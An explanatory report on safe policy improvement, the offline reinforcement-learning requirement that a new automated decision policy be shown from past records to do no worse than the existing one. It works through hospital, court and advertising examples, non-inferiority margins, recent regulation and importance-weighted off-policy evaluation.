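# Guaranteeing that a new automated decision policy does no worse than the existing one before deployment

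## What the requirement says

An automated decision policy is a rule that assigns an action to each case, such as a treatment to a patient or a release recommendation to a person under arrest. The rule may be partly random. For example, a clinic's policy might give a certain treatment to one in ten eligible patients, chosen at random. Organisations revise these rules, and a learning algorithm can propose a revision using only records collected under the old one. Someone then has to decide whether to deploy the new policy before anyone has seen it in use.

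Before deploying a new policy, an organisation can require the people proposing it to show from existing records that it will do no worse on average than the current one, apart from a small loss the organisation has agreed to accept, and to state how confident they are. Researchers call learning a policy under such a guarantee safe policy improvement. It belongs to offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn decision rules from a fixed set of past interactions. Researchers can't collect more data in this setting, so a method has to use the existing records as efficiently as possible, as *More for Less* (2023) stresses.

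### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital chooses between standard and intensive follow-up for each patient it discharges. Half of the patients are low-risk and half are high-risk, and the hospital knows which are which. It counts a case as a success if the patient is not readmitted within 30 days.

The baseline policy is the rule the hospital uses today. The proposed new policy gives intensive follow-up to all high-risk patients and no others. The hospital's records show each past patient's risk group, the kind of follow-up they received and whether they were readmitted. The value of a policy, written V, is the average outcome it would produce over the whole population. Here, V is the share of patients who would go 30 days without readmission if the hospital applied the policy to everyone.

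What the hospital did before affects how hard it is to guarantee that the new policy does no worse, so it helps to consider three versions of this baseline.

| | Chance of intensive follow-up, low-risk | Chance of intensive follow-up, high-risk | High-risk patients with intensive follow-up in 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, version A | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 250 |
| Baseline, version B | 0.1 | 0.02 | about 10 |
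| Baseline, version C | 0 | 0 | none |
| New policy | 0 | 1 | not yet in use |

Write g_H for the change in a high-risk patient's chance of success when intensive follow-up replaces standard follow-up, and g_L for the same change in a low-risk patient. Nobody knows either number, and either could be negative. Under version A, the switch moves half of the high-risk patients, a quarter of all patients, from standard to intensive follow-up. It also moves a tenth of the low-risk patients, a twentieth of all patients, in the opposite direction. Hence

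V(new) − V(baseline) = 0.25 g_H − 0.05 g_L.

The same reasoning gives 0.49 g_H − 0.05 g_L for version B and 0.5 g_H for version C.

The hospital sets a tolerance, ζ, of 0.01. This is the largest loss of value relative to the baseline that it will accept, or ten additional readmissions per 1,000 patients. Suppose that intensive follow-up makes no difference to low-risk patients. In version A, the new policy then exceeds the tolerance only if intensive follow-up lowers the success rate of high-risk patients by more than four percentage points. In version C, a drop of more than two points is enough, because the switch changes the care of twice as many high-risk patients. The hospital in version C also has no records of high-risk patients on intensive follow-up, so it can't check its data for such a drop.

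### The formal statement

The requirement in its usual form is

P( V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The failure probability δ is the largest accepted chance that the procedure approves a policy that breaks the tolerance, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The hospital sets δ at 0.05. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses almost the same inequality, where ζ is the "admissible performance loss". *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines the problem as improving on a given baseline with high probability.

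The P in the inequality refers to chance variation in the records. The value of any particular policy, including the baseline, is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it. If different patients had arrived, or the baseline's random choices had turned out differently, the hospital would hold different records, and a learning algorithm trained on them would have produced a different policy. "New" therefore means whatever policy the procedure puts into service given the records it receives. When the new policy is already written down, as in the hospital example, chance affects only whether the records lead to its approval.

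If 1,000 hospitals with the same kind of patients and the same baseline each collected their own records and ran the same procedure on them, then with δ at 0.05, at most 50 would be expected to switch to a policy more than one percentage point worse than the baseline. The confidence is a property of the procedure over many possible sets of records. It is not the share of patients who will do as well as before, because the inequality compares two averages.

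In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the required performance is at most δ. They also speak of a "safe policy", but by this they mean a belief about the policy given the observed data, not a property of the policy itself. A safe algorithm may assume only that the environment fits a certain general model of decision-making, and the guarantee must hold however the user tunes the algorithm's settings. They call a method "semi-safe" if it relies on a further assumption that is false but reasonable, such as that an average of many records follows a bell curve.

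### Three versions of the floor

The right-hand side of the inequality, V(baseline) − ζ, is the minimum acceptable value for the new policy. Papers differ in how they set this minimum and in how they define the probability.

Thomas and colleagues let the user choose a fixed minimum performance, written ρ₋, along with δ, and the algorithm must keep the chance of returning a policy below ρ₋ to at most δ. This suits an organisation whose standard comes from outside, such as a hospital whose contract specifies a success rate of 85 percent. It is less exact for comparing a new policy with an old one, because the user must supply the old policy's value as the floor, and that value is itself an estimate. In their own experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ to an empirical estimate of the initial policy's performance. If about 80 percent of the hospital's patients avoid readmission, an estimate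 of that rate from 1,000 records has a standard error of roughly 0.013, which is larger than the entire tolerance of 0.01. A floor set 0.013 too low would let through a policy that the hospital meant to exclude.

A floor relative to the baseline avoids this by leaving V(baseline) in the inequality as an unknown. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, state the condition this way and argue that its starting assumption is more natural, because an organisation that wants to improve an existing policy normally has access to that policy, whereas a fixed floor requires knowing how well the policy performs. The relative floor also has a statistical advantage. Both policies face the same patients, so any uncertainty about patients they would treat alike cancels out of the comparison. Under version A, they would treat 70 percent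 of the hospital's patients alike, and only g_H and g_L remain in the difference.

The drawback is that somebody must know the probability with which the baseline chooses each action. A hospital whose doctors followed their own judgement has no record of these probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) notes that earlier algorithms assumed a known baseline, and it addresses the case where the baseline is unknown. The 2026 work on probabilistic shielding also allows the baseline to be estimated from the records.

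The percentile criterion is older than both, and it changes the meaning of the probability. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, started from the observation that a strategy often performs quite differently from what its designer expected, because the designer estimated the model behind it from data. Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work, and updates it with the records to obtain a posterior. In the formula that the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives for the criterion, the analyst looks for the policy with the highest number y that satisfies

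P( V(policy) ≥ y | records ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here the records are fixed and the environment is uncertain. The floor y, previously an input, is now calculated as the best performance the analyst can promise with the chosen confidence.

δ then sets the degree of caution. As Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, δ = 0.5 maximises the median of the policy's possible values and δ = 0 maximises the worst case, while 0.05 is a common compromise. Setting δ to 0 may be of no use, because under the standard prior for such problems, the Dirichlet prior, every conceivable environment remains possible however many records come in, so the worst case never improves.

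The percentile problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the instances grow, and analysts have to approximate. The quality of the approximation can determine whether the guaranteed reward is a gain or a loss. Behzadian and colleagues give the example of an action with three possible results. Two bring a reward of 0.25, and the third, with a probability of under 5 percent, brings a reward of −1. The expected reward is about 0.19. To calculate a guaranteed reward, they assume the worst environment within a set that holds at least 80 percent of the posterior probability. One shape of set gives a guaranteed reward of 0.16, while another of about the same volume, based on the same records and prior, gives −0.06.

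Either kind of floor, fixed or relative, can be combined with either reading of probability. Laroche and colleagues, for example, combine a relative floor with a posterior probability. The policy must come within ζ of the baseline in environments whose total posterior probability is at least 1 − δ. The choice between the two readings matters more than the choice of floor. A frequentist guarantee, which holds over repeated sets of records, needs no prior, but Behzadian and colleagues warn that it may require an excessive amount of data to be useful. In their test on cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their best Bayesian guarantee at δ = 0.05 was 12 percent below the highest return that the average model predicted, while the best frequentist guarantee was 69 percent below it.

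The Bayesian reading's advantage here depends on the prior, as version C of the hospital example shows. If the records establish that 70 percent of high-risk patients succeed with standard follow-up, the new policy stays within the tolerance when at least 68 percent succeed with intensive follow-up. An analyst who initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely will put the probability of that at 0.32, far below 0.95, and will keep the baseline. An analyst who begins with a firm belief that intensive follow-up helps will approve the switch. The records contain no evidence about which of them is right. The frequentist reading is therefore the safer default for an organisation that has to convince outsiders who do not share its prior.

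### "No solution found"

A procedure that must always return a new policy cannot meet the requirement. The records may be too few or may not cover the actions in question, and its choice would then be a guess. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues therefore returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found".

If the algorithm returns "no solution found" under a relative floor, the user can keep the baseline, which always meets the requirement because V(baseline) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ. A fixed floor doesn't guarantee this. If a hospital requires 85 percent and currently achieves 80, "no solution found" means only that it has no recommended replacement for a policy that falls below its own standard.

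The message is also common when data are scarce. Thomas and colleagues tried their method on Mountain Car, a test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With 50 recorded attempts, the strictest form of the algorithm never changed the initial policy. With 900, it could make improvements that carried the guarantee, and a refinement in the search for new policies reduced the number needed to 400. Better policies existed all along, but there were too few records to certify one, so the failure to change the policy was not evidence against the alternatives. An organisation in that position can gather more data or look for another method.

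A procedure that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the inequality for every δ but would be worthless. Because the requirement only limits harm, Thomas and colleagues add a second instruction, that the algorithm should return the policy with the best predicted performance among those that qualify as safe.

The other consequence is that the share of approved policies that break the tolerance can exceed δ, because the failure probability counts bad approvals among all runs of the procedure, including those that end without a new policy. Suppose a procedure approves a policy in only 10 runs out of 100, and half of those policies break the tolerance. It makes 5 bad approvals in 100 runs and so complies with δ = 0.05, even though an approved policy has an even chance of being bad. The frequentist guarantee therefore doesn't support reading "95 percent confidence" on an approved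 policy as a 95 percent chance that the policy is acceptable.

### One decision or a sequence of them

In the example, the hospital makes one decision per patient. It chooses the follow-up, the case closes after 30 days, and the choice for one patient does not affect the next patient. Many policies instead make repeated decisions about the same case. If the hospital reconsidered the follow-up every week, its choice in the first week would influence the patient's condition in the second, and therefore the choice it faced then.

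The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the patient's condition), a set of actions, a reward after each action, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history. The value of a policy becomes the expected total reward over the whole sequence,

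V(policy) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one. With γ = 0 only the first reward counts, which brings back the one-step case.

The inequality does not change, but its parts become harder to handle. The tolerance is in units of value, and the scale of value has changed. If each step can earn between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total can reach 10, so a tolerance of 0.01 is proportionally ten times stricter than it was for a single decision. Thomas and colleagues avoid this confusion by rescaling total rewards to run from 0 to 1. Errors in the model are a more serious problem, because a small mistake about one transition affects every later step, and Behzadian and colleagues note that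 such mistakes can accumulate quickly. Coverage is also worse. Twelve weekly choices between two kinds of follow-up allow 4,096 courses of treatment, so even a large hospital will have few patients whose whole course matches what a new policy would have prescribed.

In both settings, the guarantee depends on the future resembling the period of the records. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilistic guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes, and that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. Similarly, if a hospital began discharging patients two days earlier than before, its old files would describe a different population, and the 95 percent figure would no longer strictly apply.

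## The case for the requirement and the case against it

An organisation that requires proof before deployment will sometimes keep its old policy when a better one is available. The argument for accepting this is that the old policy has a track record, learned policies often look better on their training data than they are, some losses are permanent, outcomes may take years to appear, and one release reaches many people at once.

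The strength of each premise depends on the setting, so it helps to test them on three cases. The medical case is AI-supported breast screening, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared with standard practice in a Swedish trial (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The judicial case is a risk score that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, consult before releasing arrestees, described in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021). The commercial case is a company's rule for choosing which advertisement each visitor sees.

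### The five premises

After years of using a baseline, staff know roughly how often it fails and have learned to catch its usual mistakes. This is true of standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. It is less true of a court's risk score, because years of use don't reveal how judges would have decided without it. Dane County studied that question with an experiment in which a judge saw the score in 948 randomly chosen cases out of 1,891. This is barely true in advertising, since a company that retrains its policy every day has a baseline that is one day old.

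Medical track records also go out of date. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drug. Trials repeatedly showed that these drugs reduce deaths from heart failure, but doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and the FDA does not know whether ACE inhibitors still have this effect when taken with them.

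Learned policies look too good because a learning algorithm compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best estimate, which is often lucky. Suppose 20 proposed rules are all exactly as good as the hospital's baseline, and the hospital estimates the value of each with an independent standard error of 0.013. On average, the best-looking rule will appear to prevent 24 readmissions per 1,000 patients, although its true gain is zero. Thomas and colleagues report this problem in the simplest version of their own algorithm, which, when records were few, tended to pick policies that had excellent predicted performance but then failed the safety test. The danger is greatest where the important outcome is rare, as in Dane County, where only 109 of the 1,891 cases led to new violent criminal activity. It is smaller for a company with millions of page views. The premise does not apply to a rule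 that a committee wrote without consulting the records.

Permanent losses are common in medicine and in court. A cancer that radiologists miss may be incurable by the time a doctor finds it. A released person may commit a violent crime, and a detained person may lose a job or a home. In advertising, by contrast, a poor choice loses the company a sale, and the company can restore the old policy the next morning. But the baseline in medicine and in court causes permanent losses too, since standard reading also misses cancers and the existing release rule detains some people unnecessarily. The possibility of permanent loss is therefore a reason to decide carefully, but it supports the baseline only if the new policy is more likely to cause such losses.

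The case for testing on old records is stronger when outcomes are slow to appear. The Swedish trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. If a screening programme introduced a harmful change without testing it first, many more women would be screened before anyone noticed. Old records already contain the outcomes, so testing on them avoids the wait, although they describe the patients and equipment of at least two years ago. By contrast, a court usually learns sooner whether a released person has returned for trial, and a company sees clicks within seconds.

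An error in shared software recurs wherever the software runs, while one radiologist's lapse affects only that radiologist's patients. An organisation can control the reach of an error more easily than anything else in the argument. For example, a company can show a new policy to one percent of its visitors first. Human judgement also limits an error's reach. The Dane County score is only advice to the judge, and the Swedish software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists, so a doctor still looked at every image.

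In advertising, the argument for the requirement is mostly about money. A company may reasonably prefer a quick live test and accept occasional losses, because it bears most of them itself. Patients and defendants bear the losses of a policy that somebody else chose for them, so the case for requiring proof before deployment is much stronger in hospitals and courts.

### Objections and replies

The requirement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change, even when the existing policy is bad. But a bad policy can be easier to replace, because a large improvement takes less data to prove than a small one. Suppose that in version A of the hospital example, 70 percent of high-risk patients succeed with standard follow-up, and low-risk patients do equally well with either. If intensive follow-up is no better for high-risk patients, the hospital needs about 6,500 records for an 80 percent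 chance of showing, at δ = 0.05, that the new policy stays within the tolerance of 0.01. If intensive follow-up raises the high-risk patients' success rate to 78 percent, the hospital needs only about 650.

The objection holds for version C, where the records can't show that intensive follow-up would be better, however bad the baseline is. A new policy can also be poor despite meeting the requirement, if the baseline is poor. An organisation can guard against this by setting a fixed minimum standard as well as requiring the policy to do no worse than the baseline.

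Another objection is that a randomised trial would answer the question directly. Chance decides which policy handles each case, so the analyst doesn't have to know how the baseline chose its actions, or hope that it sometimes chose what the new policy would. Where a trial is quick and safe, it gives better evidence than old records. But a trial applies the new policy to some of its participants, usually half, so it cannot serve as a check before first use. Old records can help decide whether a policy is good enough to enter a trial.

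Trials can also be very large. The Swedish study enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the main result appeared in January 2026. It needed so many participants because fewer than two women in 1,000 developed an interval cancer. A trial also directly tests only what it randomises. The Dane County experiment randomised whether the judge saw the score, but the formula for the score never varied, so simply comparing the two groups can't show whether a different formula would do better.

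The FDA warns that mistakes in delivering treatments or measuring outcomes can make two treatments look more alike than they are. This makes a trial fail if it is designed to find a difference, but it can make a trial falsely succeed if it is designed to show that a new treatment is not much worse. A bad policy could pass in the same way if hospital records often confuse the two kinds of follow-up.

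Small agencies may never have enough records. A hospital that needs 6,500 records but has only 500 discharges a year would take 13 years to collect them, and by then the earliest would no longer reflect how the hospital works. Ben-Michael and colleagues had the same problem with a county's bail recommendations, where the data were too noisy to support a change and their method kept the existing rule. Agencies can pool their records if their populations and practices are similar enough, or rely on a test by a larger agency. If neither is possible, the requirement keeps an old policy in place only because the agency is small. A closely supervised pilot is then more sensible than treating the lack of proof as evidence for the existing policy.

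### When testing first is worth the delay

If the new policy is better, every month of testing harms the people whom it would have helped. An organisation can compare this cost with the harm that a test would prevent. Let p be its own estimate of the probability that the new policy is harmful, meaning that it breaks the tolerance. A harmful policy causes L additional failures a year and runs for D years before staff notice and restore the baseline. A good policy prevents G failures a year, and the test takes T years. If the test never makes a mistake, testing first is better when

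p L D > (1 − p) G T.

Real tests make mistakes. A harmful policy passes with probability at most δ, and a good policy passes only with some probability q. Suppose that the organisation would use a good policy for H years, counted from today, and that it abandons any policy that fails the test. Taking δ as the actual chance that a harmful policy passes, the condition becomes

(1 − δ) p L D > (1 − p) G [ q T + (1 − q) H ].

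A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients a year and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the new policy is harmful. A harmful policy would cause 30 more readmissions a year, and a good one would prevent 10. The hospital would use a good policy for five years. Testing on existing records takes a month, with δ set to 0.05.

| Time until staff notice harm | Chance that a good policy passes | Expected readmissions that testing prevents | Expected readmissions that testing causes | Better choice |
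|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 | Deploy at once |
| 3 years | 0.9 | 17.1 | 4.6 | Test first |
| 3 years | 0.3 | 17.1 | 28.2 | Deploy at once |

Although invented, these figures show that testing first is worthwhile when harm is likely, large and slow to appear, and when the records are good enough for a good policy to pass. Of the 4.6 readmissions, only 0.6 come from the month of waiting. The other 4.0 come from the one-in-ten chance of abandoning a good policy. The requirement's most serious weakness is therefore a test that good policies usually fail.

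The calculation counts all readmissions equally, but many people think causing harm by changing a policy is worse than failing to prevent the same harm by keeping it. A hospital that counts a readmission caused by its new policy as 1.7 times as bad as one it failed to prevent would also test first in the case shown in the last row. The hospital could also start by applying the new policy to a tenth of its patients. This would reduce the expected harm to about a tenth if staff noticed problems equally quickly, but that would be harder with fewer patients.

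### Choosing the tolerance

Drug regulators have long experience of setting a tolerance. When an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that

C − T < M,

where C is the effect of the existing drug, T is the effect of the new one, and M is the non-inferiority margin. They must choose M in advance. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for C − T lies below M. This normally limits the chance of a false pass to 2.5 percent, half of the hospital's δ.

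The FDA sets the margin in two steps. M1 is the existing drug's entire presumed effect compared with a placebo, and M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. M2 can never exceed M1. The agency illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials suggested that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The lower bound of that estimate, 2.1 points, became M1. Reteplase had to keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out a larger increase in the death rate, and the FDA approved the drug.

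The hospital's tolerance ζ corresponds to M2. Suppose earlier trials show that its current follow-up raises the success rate by at least three points compared with no follow-up. A tolerance of 0.01 preserves two-thirds of that benefit, while a tolerance of 0.03 could allow a policy that is no better than no follow-up. If the baseline itself has no benefit, showing that a new policy performs almost as well does not show that the new policy works.

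A stricter tolerance requires more data. Halving ζ from 0.01 to 0.005 would raise the number of records needed in the earlier calculation from 6,500 to about 26,000. The FDA generally wants a stricter margin when failure is irreversible, as with death. But it rarely requires large heart trials to show that a new drug preserves more than half of the old drug's effect, because a stricter margin would usually make the trial too big to run.

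The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025 consultation draft) is stricter. If no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, researchers should admit that they cannot prove their claim to the expected standard, rather than choose a margin because they can meet it. The agency also does not accept a fixed fraction of the old drug's benefit as enough to justify a margin clinically, because a large benefit from the old drug does not make a large loss acceptable. This is the better model for automated policies, because a hospital replacing its policy needs to know how much its patients might lose, and the FDA's method is mainly a way to show that a new drug works at all.

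The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another advantage, but the European Medicines Agency does not let researchers planning a trial use an assumed advantage to justify one. For automated policies, the assumed advantage is often saved staff time. A hospital that would accept more readmissions in exchange should first establish that the policy does save time.

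The result of the Swedish screening trial depended on the margin. Gommers and colleagues allowed the interval cancer rate to be up to 20 percent higher with AI, or about 0.35 more cancers per 1,000 women at the rate they observed under standard reading. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. With a margin of 15 percent, screening with AI would have failed the test on the same data, even though the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

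A policy can also pass when the evidence shows it is worse, if the whole confidence interval favours the baseline but stays within the margin. An organisation that accepts such a loss at every update may lose far more in total than the margin allows for a single update.

### What regulators required in 2025 and 2026

Some governments now ask for a comparison with current practice before an automated system is used. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include medical diagnosis, bail and pretrial release. Before deployment, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment that states the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". A reviewer who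 did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

OMB's requirement is much weaker than the formal requirement in this report. An agency can support its comparison with either metrics or "qualitative analysis", and OMB sets no tolerance or confidence level. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can also waive individual rules after a written risk assessment. The rules apply only to federal agencies, so they don't cover a county court like the one in Dane County.

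Britain sets a more demanding standard for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims, summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim sets a fixed minimum, while the second is relative and allows no loss of safety. The Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), which opened a consultation on the draft principles in June, describes the standard as higher than that of the average human driver. This avoids using the average driver's mistakes as the baseline, but it could also delay vehicles that are safer than the average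 driver but less safe than a careful and competent one.

Utah chose to closely supervise a prescription-renewal system from the company Doctronic. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce assured the state's medical board that a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal during the first phase before it goes to a pharmacy. Accounts differ on when this phase ends and what follows. According to Healthesystems, it covers 250 patients, and physicians review decisions for the next 1,000 patients after they are made. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes prior review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10 percent of prescriptions.

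Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Agreement is also a weak substitute for a policy's value. If two policies take the same action in 91 percent of cases, their success rates can still differ by up to 9 percentage points, so that level of agreement cannot show that the new policy is at most one point worse than the existing one.

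Utah also had to decide what counted as current practice. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic should not need access to patients' full electronic health records, because telehealth services already renew prescriptions without them. The comparison is fair if those services are the baseline. But a system could be no worse than a telehealth service and still be worse than a family doctor who knows the patient, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a system passes.

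## Estimating a new policy's value from the old policy's records

In version A of the hospital example, the baseline gave intensive follow-up to half of the high-risk patients, and the new policy would give it to all of them. An analyst can therefore count each high-risk patient who received intensive follow-up as two patients, the second standing in for a similar patient who received standard follow-up. This is importance weighting, the basic method of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating one policy's value from another policy's records.

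### Weighting the records

For each record, let x be what the hospital knew about the patient, a the follow-up it chose, and r the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for readmission. The importance weight is

w = P_new(a | x) / P_old(a | x).

The denominator is the logging probability, the chance that the old policy would choose the action it did choose. With n records, the estimate of the new policy's value is

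V̂(new) = (1/n) Σ w r,

where Σ means a sum over all the records.

Suppose 78 percent of high-risk patients succeed with intensive follow-up and 70 percent with standard follow-up, while 90 percent of low-risk patients succeed with either. A typical set of 1,000 records under version A looks like this.

| Patient and recorded follow-up | Records | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
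| High-risk, intensive | 250 | 195 | 2 | 390 |
| High-risk, standard | 250 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-risk, intensive | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-risk, standard | 450 | 405 | 1.11 | 450 |

The weighted successes add up to 840, so the estimated value of the new policy is 0.84. The unweighted successes add up to 820, so the baseline's value is 0.82 and the estimated gain is 0.02.

To see why the method works in general, consider all patients with the same x. The old policy gives action a to a share P_old(a | x) of them, so their average weighted outcome is

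Σₐ P_old(a | x) × [P_new(a | x) / P_old(a | x)] × E[r | x, a] = Σₐ P_new(a | x) × E[r | x, a],

where E[r | x, a] is the average outcome of action a in such patients. The old policy's probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the average outcome that the new policy would produce. Averaging over all values of x gives V(new). The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that its errors average out to zero over many possible sets of records.

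The cancellation needs overlap, meaning that the old policy had a positive chance of taking every action the new policy may take. The left-hand sum leaves out any action the old policy never took, and Thomas and colleagues note that the estimate is then too low. In version C, where nobody received intensive follow-up, every high-risk record has a weight of 0 and every low-risk record has a weight of 1. The formula gives 0.45 instead of the true 0.84, as if every high-risk patient had been readmitted.

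### Two refinements

Chance rarely divides the patients as evenly as in the table. If 260 high-risk patients in version A had received intensive follow-up and 203 of them had succeeded, their success rate would still be 78 percent, but the estimate would rise to 0.856. That error is larger than the hospital's whole tolerance of 0.01. The self-normalised estimate, also called weighted importance sampling, removes most of it by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

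V̂(new) = Σ w r / Σ w.

The weights now add up to 1,020, and the estimate is 0.839. A self-normalised estimate also stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, whereas the plain estimate can give a success rate above 100 percent.

The disadvantage of the self-normalised estimate is that it is biased when few records carry weight. If only one record has a positive weight, the estimate equals that patient's outcome. The bias disappears as records accumulate, but only if there is overlap. In version C, the self-normalised estimate is 0.90, which is the success rate of low-risk patients. This is more dangerous than the plain estimate's 0.45 because it looks plausible and overstates the new policy's value. Thomas and colleagues use the self-normalised estimate to predict which candidate policy will perform best, but they base the safety test on the plain estimate.

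The doubly robust estimate adds a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action for each patient. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂(new) = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ P_new(a | x) m(x, a) + w (r − m(x, a_rec)) ],

where a_rec is the recorded action. If the model predicts well, the differences r − m are small on average, and the weights have less noise to magnify. The estimate is also correct on average if either the model or the logging probabilities are right.

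Suppose the hospital believes it gave intensive follow-up to half of its high-risk patients, but the true share was 40 percent. Its 1,000 records then contain 200 high-risk patients who received intensive follow-up, of whom 156 succeeded. With the incorrect weight of 2, the plain estimate is 0.762 instead of 0.84, an error of 0.078. Suppose also that the model predicts a success rate of 75 percent for these patients instead of 78. The doubly robust estimate is 0.837, an error of only 0.003 even though both the weight and the model are wrong. This error is the product of the 20 percent error in the weighting and the 3-point error in the model, halved because high-risk patients are half of the population.

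*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to derive how accurate the two parts must be. If an analyst puts estimated logging probabilities into the plain formula, the error in those probabilities must shrink about as fast as 1/√n. With the doubly robust formula, it is enough for both errors to shrink as fast as 1/n^¼. For 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, this means errors of 0.1 are small enough, rather than 0.01. The analyst must fit both parts on different records from those used for the estimate. The doubly robust estimate will still be wrong if both parts are badly wrong.

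### What the records must contain

All three estimates need the logging probabilities. Software that chooses partly at random can store the probability of each decision. When doctors made the decisions, as in the critical care records used in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, the analyst must estimate the probabilities from how often they chose each action for similar patients. The result therefore depends on which patients the analyst considers similar.

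The records must also contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sickest patients may receive fluids earlier and still do worse, so fluids would appear harmful in an analysis that ignores severity. In the derivation above, E[r | x, a] would then reflect which patients received the action as well as the action's effect. No statistical test can confirm that the records contain all such factors, as *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stresses, so someone who knows how the decisions were made has to judge.

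Even complete records lose information when an analyst condenses them. Gottesman and colleagues used a computer to sort patients' measurements into 100 groups, then learned a treatment policy from the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

Overlap needs to be well above zero. Sawarni and colleagues assume that each of two actions had a probability of at least κ for every kind of patient, which caps every weight at 1/κ. In version B, where 2 percent of high-risk patients received intensive follow-up, κ is 0.02 and a single patient can count as 50. If an organisation always applied a fixed rule, there is no overlap wherever a new policy would depart from it, so weighting cannot evaluate the change.

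Finally, the organisation must measure outcomes in the same way for all cases. If nurses phone only the patients on intensive follow-up, and so learn of their readmissions to other hospitals, intensive follow-up will look worse than it is. Outcomes that are missing for reasons related to the patient's condition can also distort the estimate. In the sepsis data that *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) examined, about 72 percent of patients lacked a complete 48-hour treatment history, mostly because they had left intensive care early. Dropping them would leave a sicker group, so the paper gives extra weight to complete histories that resemble the incomplete ones.

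### How much the weighted records are worth

A few heavily weighted records contain less information than many equally weighted ones. The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of equally weighted records:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

When there is overlap, the average weight is 1, so n_eff is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. In version A, half of the patients are high-risk. Half of these have a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of 0, so their mean squared weight is 2. For low-risk patients, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × (1/0.9)², or about 1.11. The mean over all patients is about 1.56, so 10,000 records give an n_eff of about 6,400.

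In version B, a high-risk patient on intensive follow-up has a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. The mean squared weight is 0.02 × 50² = 50 for high-risk patients and about 25.6 over all patients, so the 10,000 records have an effective sample size of only about 390. The standard error of the self-normalised estimate is then about 0.02, compared with 0.005 in version A, so a true loss of twice the tolerance could easily go unnoticed.

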